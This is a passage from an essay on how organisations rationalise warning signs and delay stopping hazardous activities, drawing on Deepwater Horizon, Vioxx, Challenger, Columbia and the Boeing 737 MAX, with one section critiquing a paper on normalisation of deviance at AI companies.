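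The leak was a reasonable explanation for the strange readings, but if it was correct, the pressure should have stayed at zero after the repair. The crew released the pressure again, and about 15 barrels of fluid came out. Nobody had calculated how much to expect, which would have been three to five barrels. The pressure then rose to 773 psi before the crew released it a third time. Over the next 30 to 40 minutes it reached 1,400 psi, close to what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

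According to BP's witnesses, the Transocean supervisor Jason Anderson said that heavy fluid in the riser was pressing on the rubber seal and passing pressure into the well below. He called this a bladder effect and told BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, that it happened all the time. The driller said he had seen it too. A BP trainee asked about it and accepted the explanation, though he later agreed it made no sense. Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have eliminated it.

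Vidrine was uneasy enough to insist on another test, this time using the kill line, a separate pipe leading into the same well. Its pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi, and the two readings should have matched because both pipes led into the same well. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that BP had pumped into the well earlier that day, partly to avoid having to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The men accepted the zero reading as proof that the cement was sound and went on to replace the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater.

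It is unclear how firmly anyone challenged them. The National Commission found that shortly before 9 p.m. Vidrine told Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, by phone that the crew had resolved the problems with the test. Quimbee's *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig Deepwater Horizon*, a summary of the later court case, states that Hafle advised Vidrine not to count the test as a success. If so, the work continued even though a qualified outsider had rejected the crew's interpretation while there was still time to act.

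The commission's investigators thought the men had assumed from the start that the cement was good, and had then run tests and proposed explanations until they convinced themselves it was. This is close to Kunda's description of motivated reasoning. The bladder effect was a poor theory, but it came from an experienced man who claimed to have seen it many times, and the kill line gave a favourable reading. The length of the discussion also suggests that the men wanted to agree. Vidrine later told BP's interviewers that he kept bringing up the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it funny.

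Ignorance also explains much of the episode. Neither company had a standard procedure for the test or trained people to interpret it, and BP's instructions for Macondo gave no criteria for passing or failing. People who do not know what a failed test looks like can misread one even if they have no wish for it to pass. Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect to BP's managers within a week of the explosion, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. This suggests that he believed it, although by then he also had a strong reason to defend his decision. Anderson and the driller died in the accident and could not give their accounts, and Transocean disputes the account of BP's witnesses.

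In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and 67% at fault, and Transocean negligent and 30% at fault, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. Their staff's poor reasoning at the wellhead did not excuse either company for leaving them ill-prepared to interpret the test.

### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

People on the rig believed a false explanation for a few hours, but the drug company Merck relied on a much better one for about four years. Merck sold rofecoxib, under the brand name Vioxx, as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial called VIGOR, published in 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut complications, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

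The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was medically arguable. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, and doctors give aspirin to prevent heart attacks for that reason. Three studies of naproxen users published in 2002 reached conclusions similar to Merck's. Merck also had data from trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo. In November 2004, its chief executive told a US Senate committee that the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events until the last one (Medical Xpress, 2009).

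The weakness of the naproxen explanation was that, to account for the whole difference in VIGOR, naproxen would have had to prevent about three heart attacks in four, considerably more than aspirin does. The trial recorded few heart attacks, however, so the true difference could have been much smaller. Naproxen might also have protected some patients while Vioxx harmed others, in which case the explanation would have been partly right but Vioxx would still have been unsafe.

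In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prompted a change to the label of Vioxx to draw attention to the possible risk to the heart, but the drug stayed on sale. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, notes that some observational studies were also pointing to a higher risk of heart attack or sudden death, but that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials was still lacking.

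The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck had set up to study the bowel. In it, 2,587 patients who had previously had growths in the large bowel took either Vioxx or a placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib (2008)*, the final analysis of the heart data, gives the dose as 25 mg a day, half the dose in VIGOR, and the planned treatment as three years. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about twice the rate of those on placebo. Naproxen could not explain this, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it. Merck ended the trial early and withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004.

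Joseph Ross and colleagues later asked when the risk could first have been detected. They pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 patients that Merck had conducted before the withdrawal, and calculated the relative risk an analyst would have found at successive dates. A relative risk of 1 means the risk was the same with Vioxx as with placebo.

| Data available by | Relative risk with Vioxx | 95% confidence interval | P value |
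|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | not given here | below 0.001 |

On these figures, the risk reached the usual standard of statistical significance more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis used flawed methods and reached wrong conclusions, and every member of Ross's team was or had been a consultant for people suing the company.

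The two sides counted different events, which may explain part of the disagreement. Merck's chief executive referred to confirmed heart events. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause, as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events that the trial doctors had reported. The broader count gives an analyst more data but includes deaths that had nothing to do with the heart. Repeated looks at accumulating data also raise the odds of a false alarm, and Ross's team knew before starting that Merck had withdrawn the drug.

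Even so, a company does not have to wait for statistical significance before it stops. The December 2000 figures were consistent with a slight benefit, but also with a nearly sixfold increase in risk. If the drug had been withdrawn, most patients would only have had to switch to another painkiller, with some extra danger to the stomach. When stopping does so little harm to the people at risk, even a modest probability that the drug is harming the heart can justify it. Merck stood to lose an entire product, so it had reason to ask for stronger proof.

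### Telling an honest explanation from a rationalisation

Nearly every warning has an innocent explanation that might be true, and a firm that rejected every such explanation would stop constantly. An outsider cannot read the motives of the person offering an explanation, so it is easier to examine what the explanation implies and how the organisation handles it.

An innocent explanation makes a worrying observation less alarming by suggesting that it would often occur even if the activity were safe. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the cement in a well has failed. Failed cement makes the pressure climb in 95% of tests, and sound cement does so in 5%. After seeing the pressure climb, the manager should put the probability of failure at

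(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%.

Now a trusted colleague persuades the manager that the pressure also climbs in half of all sound wells. Replacing 0.05 with 0.5 lowers the probability to 17%. That is much less alarming, but it is still higher than before the test and far too high a risk of a blowout. A plausible explanation therefore has to lower the probability further than this to justify carrying on.

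To do better, a harmless explanation must make a prediction that would probably fail if the danger were real. The leaking-seal explanation on Deepwater Horizon predicted that repairing the seal would end the pressure build-up. Merck's theory about naproxen predicted that Vioxx would look no worse than a placebo. The bladder-effect explanation had effectively failed already, because the pressure kept returning after the crew released it. Anderson's remark that this happened all the time made that explanation harder to test, since every new build-up could then count as another example.

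The person who checks the prediction should be someone who would welcome a different answer, or at least has no stake in this one. The men on the rig could have called BP's engineers on shore before accepting the result, but the available evidence suggests they did not. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people should be told about the outside check before the data arrive, so that they expect it while still forming a view. The organisation also needs to set a deadline for the answer and decide beforehand what will happen if none has arrived by then. Without a deadline, people can keep looking for better evidence indefinitely, as Ditto and Lopez's participants did when they waited for the paper to change colour.

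The remaining question is whether the activity continues during the check, and who bears the risk if it does.

| Explanation | Prediction | Who checked it, and when | Did the activity continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking seal on the rig | Pressure stays at zero after the repair | The crew, within the hour; it failed | No, the mud was still in the riser |
| Bladder effect | Pressure does not return after release | Nobody treated its return as a failure | Yes, the crew went on to remove the mud |
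| Protective effect of naproxen | Vioxx looks no worse than a placebo | Merck, in its own trials; it failed in 2004 | Yes, patients kept taking the drug |

An honest explanation can do badly on these questions, because some true explanations take years to confirm and a small firm may have no independent expert to consult. A cynical manager could also propose a prediction that is almost certain to come true. The questions are most useful for deciding what to do while the explanation is still in doubt.

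## How surviving warnings shifts the burden of proof

A weak explanation for a warning becomes easier to believe each time the activity goes ahead and nobody gets hurt. After enough repetitions, people may come to see the warning sign as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

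Normalisation can also shift the burden of proof. A cautious organisation proceeds only after someone shows that an activity is safe. Once a run of successes makes the activity seem routine, the organisation may proceed unless an objector can show that it is dangerous.

### O-ring damage before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol built them in segments for the US space agency NASA, whose Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. Each joint between segments had a primary rubber O-ring to keep the hot gas in and a secondary one as a back-up. Neither organisation expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how both came to accept that it did.

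In a 1977 test, internal pressure made the joint open slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged and wrote two protest memos, which his branch chief signed and sent. The commission found no reply to them. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as having no dependable back-up and noted that a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a back-up, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still assumed that the secondary ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

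By then the rings had already begun to burn. Technicians took the boosters apart after each flight, and four of their discoveries stand out.

| Launch | What technicians found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody considered it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Damage to primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted that more damage might occur |
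| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had passed a primary ring and heated the secondary one | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring at a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring had also eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The engineers did have a technical argument in 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. But erosion on the April 1985 flight was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Marshall blamed a leak test that had used too little air pressure to expose a faulty ring, and raised the pressure. But the test air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and these holes concentrated the hot gas on the rubber.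 As Thiokol raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

Under Marshall's written definition of a launch constraint, an open problem blocked launches until engineers had solved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, testified that in practice he checked whether the latest damage fell within previous experience. That test is much easier to pass, and each flight with worse damage makes it easier still by widening the range of previous experience. Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger.

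Senior managers knew little of this. In February 1985, Marshall sent NASA headquarters a single chart condensed from an 18-page analysis of the damage. The chart left out the possible effect of cold. Headquarters did receive a detailed history of the erosion that August, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, said Marshall had requested this. Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. According to Mulloy, they did so by mistake.

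### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for launch time on 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). To seal the joint, the rubber ring had to spring back within a fraction of a second of ignition. Thiokol had measured how quickly it did so after being squeezed. The ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

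Thiokol's engineers raised the alarm that afternoon, and at 8.45 p.m. began presenting their case by telephone to managers at Marshall and the launch site in Florida. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the damaged joints, described the jet-black soot he had seen after the January 1985 flight. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F.

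George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said NASA might have to wait until April if the limit were 53°F.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. They relied on a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. They also relied on the secondary ring, although NASA had officially stopped treating it as a dependable backup three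 years earlier.

Lund later tried to explain his change of mind. In previous reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because only one of the six joints they sealed on Challenger leaked.

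When evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. No shuttle had ever launched in weather as cold as that forecast for Challenger, so the data were bound to be inconclusive. Suppose the data available the night before the launch were consistent with any probability of failure between 1% and 20%. A manager who required proof that the risk was below 1% before launching would have waited, while one who required proof that it was above 10% before cancelling would have launched, even if both had read the data equally carefully.

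Normalisation also shaped Thiokol's proposed temperature limit. The engineers chose 53°F because a shuttle had flown at that temperature and survived. But the damage on that flight had alarmed them, so it gave little reason to think 53°F was safe. The choice also made their recommendation easier to attack, because it seemed to rest on precedent rather than on any property of the rubber.

The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The launch director and the two most senior managers of the shuttle programme testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Presidential Commission found that no safety specialist had taken part in the call because nobody had thought to invite one.

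### What 24 safe flights can prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 previous flights has some force, and statistics can measure how much. If each flight independently has a probability p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)^24.

| Probability of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 4% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 12% | 5% |

If each flight had an 11.7% chance of failure, the shuttle would have had a 5% chance of flying as many times as it did without a loss. With 95% confidence, therefore, the record ruled out only failure rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. A shuttle that killed its crew on average once every 25 flights would have had a better than one-in-three chance of the same record. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss, which would have taken 33 years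 at the 1985 pace of nine flights a year.

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one shot concludes that the next is less dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, because a roulette player knows the odds and so learns nothing from surviving, whereas nobody knew the shuttle's failure rate. Safe flights were therefore evidence of lower risk, though much weaker than they feel. A manager who initially thought failure rates of 1% and 10% per flight were equally likely should, after 24 safe flights, put the chance of the 10% rate at about 9%. The manager's average estimate of the risk should fall from 5.5% to 1.8%.

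But the calculation treats every flight as a repeat of the same trial. The 24 successes were very little evidence about a launch 22 degrees colder than any before it. The count also ignores the condition of the joints after each flight. A scorched joint has survived, but it is evidence of a higher risk on the next flight than a clean one is.

NASA's engineering culture made such calculations unlikely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reported that the agency resisted probabilistic risk analysis, and quoted Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything". After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit used the O-rings as a worked example in its recommendations for improving NASA's methods.

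### The flights missing from the graph

During the teleconference, the participants compared temperatures only for the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Seven flights had such damage in the joints between booster segments, the type that failed on Challenger. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) examined this comparison in an article whose introduction Cherry reprints in the student handout *Challenger*. Plotted alone, the seven points make a U shape, with the most damage at the coldest temperature, 53°F, and the next most at 75°F. The participants concluded that the record gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

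They had left out the undamaged flights because they assumed these held no information about damage. Simonoff (1999) lists the full record for the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and it looks quite different.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

Every cold flight had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

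(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.4%.

The pattern holds even among the 15 flights that had the higher-pressure leak test, so the test pressure alone does not explain it, although Thiokol had adopted that pressure for these joints before all four cold launches. All four cold flights had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would still be only about 1%. These percentages somewhat overstate the evidence because they depend on a line between cold and warm drawn after seeing the results, but the bench tests had already given a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold. The damaged flight at 75°F, which seems to contradict the pattern, was also a milder case than it seemed. Simonoff notes that gas had passed its two affected rings without eroding them, while the damaged rings on all the other flights had eroded.

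Using only data from before the accident, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for a warmer day would have been worthwhile unless the delay cost more than about a tenth of the value of the shuttle and its crew. The 31°F estimate extrapolates far below the coldest temperature in the data, so the true probability could have been much lower or higher. Still, a manager could have obtained a rough estimate that night from data that Thiokol and NASA already held.

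### How people judge a narrow escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people learn from near misses. Participants, some of them from NASA, judged a fictional manager running an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager more favourably after a lucky escape than after a failure, even though the two outcomes differed only by luck. In a related experiment, people steering an imaginary Mars rover took more risk when they knew earlier missions had come through similar hazards unharmed.

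Rating a fictional manager is much easier than deciding whether to ground a fleet, and these experiments cannot show how much the effect influenced any real launch. But if organisations judge their own staff the same way, they will promote people who took bad risks and got away with them. Those people will then have the seniority and the personal experience to dismiss the next warning.

NASA repeated much of the pattern with the shuttle Columbia. Foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. In January 2003 a large piece hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Choo (2008) describes in *Organizational disasters* how engineers and a contractor's manager made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The mission's managers turned them all down, partly because the requests had not gone through the proper channels and partly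 because taking the pictures might delay the mission. They also did not believe foam could do critical damage, so they saw no need for pictures. The engineers therefore needed evidence of danger to get the pictures that could have supplied it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

### Did the managers know the risk?

Vaughan thought that the people who approved Challenger's launch sincerely believed it was safe. In her account, they were competent people who followed the normal procedures, and those procedures repeatedly gave them reasons to think the joint was acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and choose to break it.

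The Rogers Commission was harsher. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission held that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Those are different accusations, because a manager who merely should have known may have been sincere but careless rather than knowingly risking other people's lives.

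The stakes make it unlikely that managers knowingly gambled. Early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, so managers who privately believed that the risk was anywhere near 13% had little to gain from refusing, and an accident would badly hurt both NASA and Thiokol. Hardy and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that they would have opposed the launch had they known how widely Thiokol's engineers objected, although both had an obvious interest in saying so afterwards.

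Schedule pressure still seems to have mattered. Mulloy's remark about April suggests that he saw more at stake than a few hours' delay, because a 53°F limit would have restricted later launches too. Marshall also broke NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to the next level of management. The evidence best fits a middle position in which managers believed the launch was safe, but pressure had led them to require less evidence for that belief than they would have required to believe it was unsafe.

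The dispute affects which remedies would work. Heavier penalties, such as liability, would mainly deter a manager who knowingly gambles. A complete graph of the temperature data could change the mind of a manager who sincerely believes the launch is safe, whereas a gambler already knows the risk. An independent reviewer who can refuse a launch until someone shows that it is safe would help in both cases, though over the years the reviewer may come to share the beliefs of the people under review.

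### Normalisation among AI developers

Barkett, Graham and their co-authors argue that the same process is under way at companies developing AI. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research on accidents and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

| Mechanism | In the earlier accidents | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A slipping schedule at NASA | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
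| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which divisions and reporting lines block information | Reactor operators could not tell what was happening inside the plant | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

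The evidence for the right-hand column is uneven. The self-written safety policies are public, and several safety researchers have left AI companies complaining that products took priority. There is much less evidence that the burden of proof has shifted "in a manner structurally identical" to NASA's. Barkett and colleagues support that claim with four works on AI competition and strategy, three of which date from 2018 or earlier, rather than records of any decision inside a company. A safe record does lower a reasonable estimate of the risk, as the shuttle arithmetic shows, so they also go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

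In one respect, past success may be even weaker evidence of safety for AI developers than it was for NASA, because a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, while most shuttle flights used boosters of much the same design. If a model has handled three million requests without serious harm, and the requests are independent, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about one in a million. That figure applies to the old model and the kinds of request it received. The developer of a more capable successor is in a position closer to that of the shuttle managers, who had data down to 53°F and had to decide whether to launch at 31°F.

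A more basic weakness of the comparison is its choice of cases. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". Suppose five of 1,000 hazardous programmes have a serious accident after a period of drift. Drift led to an accident half the time if ten programmes drifted, but only 1% of the time if 500 did. An investigator who studied three of the five accidents would find the same history of ignored warnings either way.

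Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in all five industries it covered, from rail to healthcare. They take this as support for their argument, but it also suggests that normalisation may be common in organisations that never have a catastrophe. If so, finding it at an AI company would be a poor predictor of disaster. It could still be a good reason to act, since even a 1% chance of disaster may exceed the stopping threshold when the harm is large enough.

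AI developers also differ from NASA in the 1980s. Barkett and colleagues grant that people in the field are far more aware of such dangers, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a developer can suspend work after a serious warning. But a model's flaws are harder to measure than a burnt ring. AI also has no mature safety standard from which a company could visibly depart, so whatever companies currently do tends to become the standard.

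Barkett and colleagues propose examining successive versions of the companies' safety policies to distinguish drift from ordinary learning. A company that is learning should revise its rules after new information about safety, while one that is normalising risk should loosen them after competitive events such as a rival's release. This test would at least use evidence available before an accident. However, a rival's release can also bring new information about safety, so a company that relaxes its rules at that moment can cite either reason.

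## The lesser measures tried before a stop

An organisation that accepts a warning has many options between carrying on unchanged and stopping. It can ask for more data, warn users, retrain them, repair the product or restrict its use. These measures are often the right response, but they can also delay a stop for months, because each one gives managers a reason to continue while they wait to see whether it has worked.

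### The usual sequence

Managers tend to start with the measure that disrupts the activity least. The order varies, and firms often skip a step or take two at once, but a typical sequence is as follows.

| Step | Why it appeals | What the organisation then waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more data | It costs little and commits nobody to a view | The results |
| Warn users | It takes days and shows concern | Signs that users behave differently |
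| Retrain users | It leaves the product alone | Users to finish the course and perform better |
| Patch the product | It promises to remove the cause | Engineers to design, test and install the repair |
| Restrict use | It keeps most of the revenue | Evidence that the remaining use is safe |
| Stop | It ends the exposure | The conditions for restarting |

Managers can quickly cancel most of the early steps if the alarm proves false, and can cite them when a regulator or journalist asks what the firm has done. Warnings and retraining also suit the maker because they imply that the product is sound and its users need to take more care. After an accident, the maker can point to instructions that the user did not follow. The 2002 change to the Vioxx label added a warning but left the drug on sale. AI developers sometimes restrict a product before they withdraw it.

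After each new safety measure, evidence about the risk has to be collected again. Suppose a machine has injured three workers and its maker adds a guard. The injuries happened on machines without guards, so the maker can fairly argue that they no longer show how dangerous the machine is. Workers go on using the guarded machine while someone collects evidence about it. If a fourth worker is hurt, the maker can improve the guard and make the same argument again.

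When a firm tries one lesser measure after another, a large risk can build up without anybody deciding to accept it. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of a serious accident each month, and the firm tries four measures in turn. Each takes three months to assess and does not reduce the risk. At each decision the managers accept a risk of about 3%. Over the year the total is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, which they might have refused if asked to accept it at the start.

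### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had overstated the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS, flight-control software that relied on that one sensor, reacted as though the nose were too high. It used the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep it up. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

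According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November directing pilots to an existing checklist for a stabiliser that moves without their command. The FAA made the procedure mandatory the next day in an emergency airworthiness directive. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might have distracted crews in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

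Boeing also started to redesign the software. On 27 November its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Soon afterwards, the FAA expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, adding nearly 150 to the fleet between the two crashes.

The warning to pilots could work only if they responded correctly and in time. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA had concluded 99 crews out of 100 could respond correctly within ten seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or its customers.

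Neither Boeing nor the FAA became noticeably more worried over the winter. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about the revised MCAS. On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a one-off. On 1 March an FAA official told Boeing he doubted that reading would be enough, but agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators on 13 March.

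Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In written answers published by the House Transportation Committee (2020), Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, wrote that the pilots correctly identified the procedure in the FAA's directive but could not carry it out properly. They cut power to the stabiliser while it was still out of position, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to recover. Endsley also criticised the directive for failing to explain MCAS or require training on it.

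By 12 March, aviation authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the aircraft, as had airlines in several other countries. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review gave it no basis for doing the same. FlightGlobal (2019) reported that the FAA had completed a new risk analysis that day, which the agency later cited in support of its decision to ground the aircraft.

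On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two aircraft had followed similar paths before they crashed. Investigators had also recovered a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami recommended a grounding, and the FAA ordered it at 3 p.m. The FAA had required evidence that the crashes shared a cause, while the other authorities had acted on the resemblance alone. That requirement delayed the American grounding by only a day or two, whereas the decision to rely on pilots had kept the aircraft flying for more than four months.

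Boeing's fix was meant to take six weeks but took far longer. When the House committee finished its report, 22 months after the meeting with the pilots, the FAA had still not let the aircraft return to service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive with a much longer list of requirements, including new flight-control software, new display software, revised crew procedures and changes to the stabiliser wiring.

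### The expected harm of waiting

The FAA estimated the remaining risk on 3 December 2018, about four weeks after its directive. It expected 15.4 further crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The crash estimate was 770 times the 0.02 threshold above which the FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive, but the agency had already issued one.

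The House committee pointed out that 15 crashes in 30 years is one every two years. That average overstates the danger in the first months, because the FAA's estimate was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and fewer than 400 were flying. A rough calculation can correct for this. Assume that each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years with a constant risk, and that an average of 400 are in service during the seven months from December 2018 to July 2019. The expected number of crashes during the wait is then

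15.4 × (400 × 7/12) / (4,800 × 30) = 0.025.

That is a chance of about one in 40, or about five expected deaths at roughly 190 deaths per crash. If the fleet's life were about 45 years, the figure Good Morning America gave, the risk would be a third lower.

If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected deaths cost $47 million, or about $17,000 per aircraft for each month the 400 aircraft would have stood idle. Grounding an airliner surely costs more than that, so keeping the MAX flying was defensible on the FAA's own figures.

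Those figures depended on the assumption about crews. If a malfunction causes a crash only when the pilots respond wrongly, and one crew in 100 does so, then 0.025 expected crashes implies 2.5 expected malfunctions. The FAA was in effect predicting that two or three more crews would face the same emergency as the Lion Air pilots by July, and that nearly all of them would survive it. The Wall Street Journal's *Regulators Found High Risk of Emergency After First Boeing MAX Crash* (2019) fits this reading, since its sources said the FAA's analysis had shown that a similar cockpit emergency was likely within months.

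The result changes greatly if more crews fail.

| Crews that respond wrongly | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths | Grounding is worthwhile if it costs less than (per aircraft per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.025 | 5 | $17,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 47 | $170,000 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.62 | 118 | $420,000 |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the top row. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once needed a similar probability for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100. The second MAX crash suggests that the true figure was higher, though a single crash cannot establish the rate. With about 330 aircraft in service on average between 3 December and 10 March, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1% if one crew in 100 failed, and about 21% if one in four did.

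In 2022 an expert panel convened by the US National Academies recommended that the FAA show how much its estimates change when the inputs change. According to The Columbian, the agency refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

### Davis-Besse and the postponed inspection

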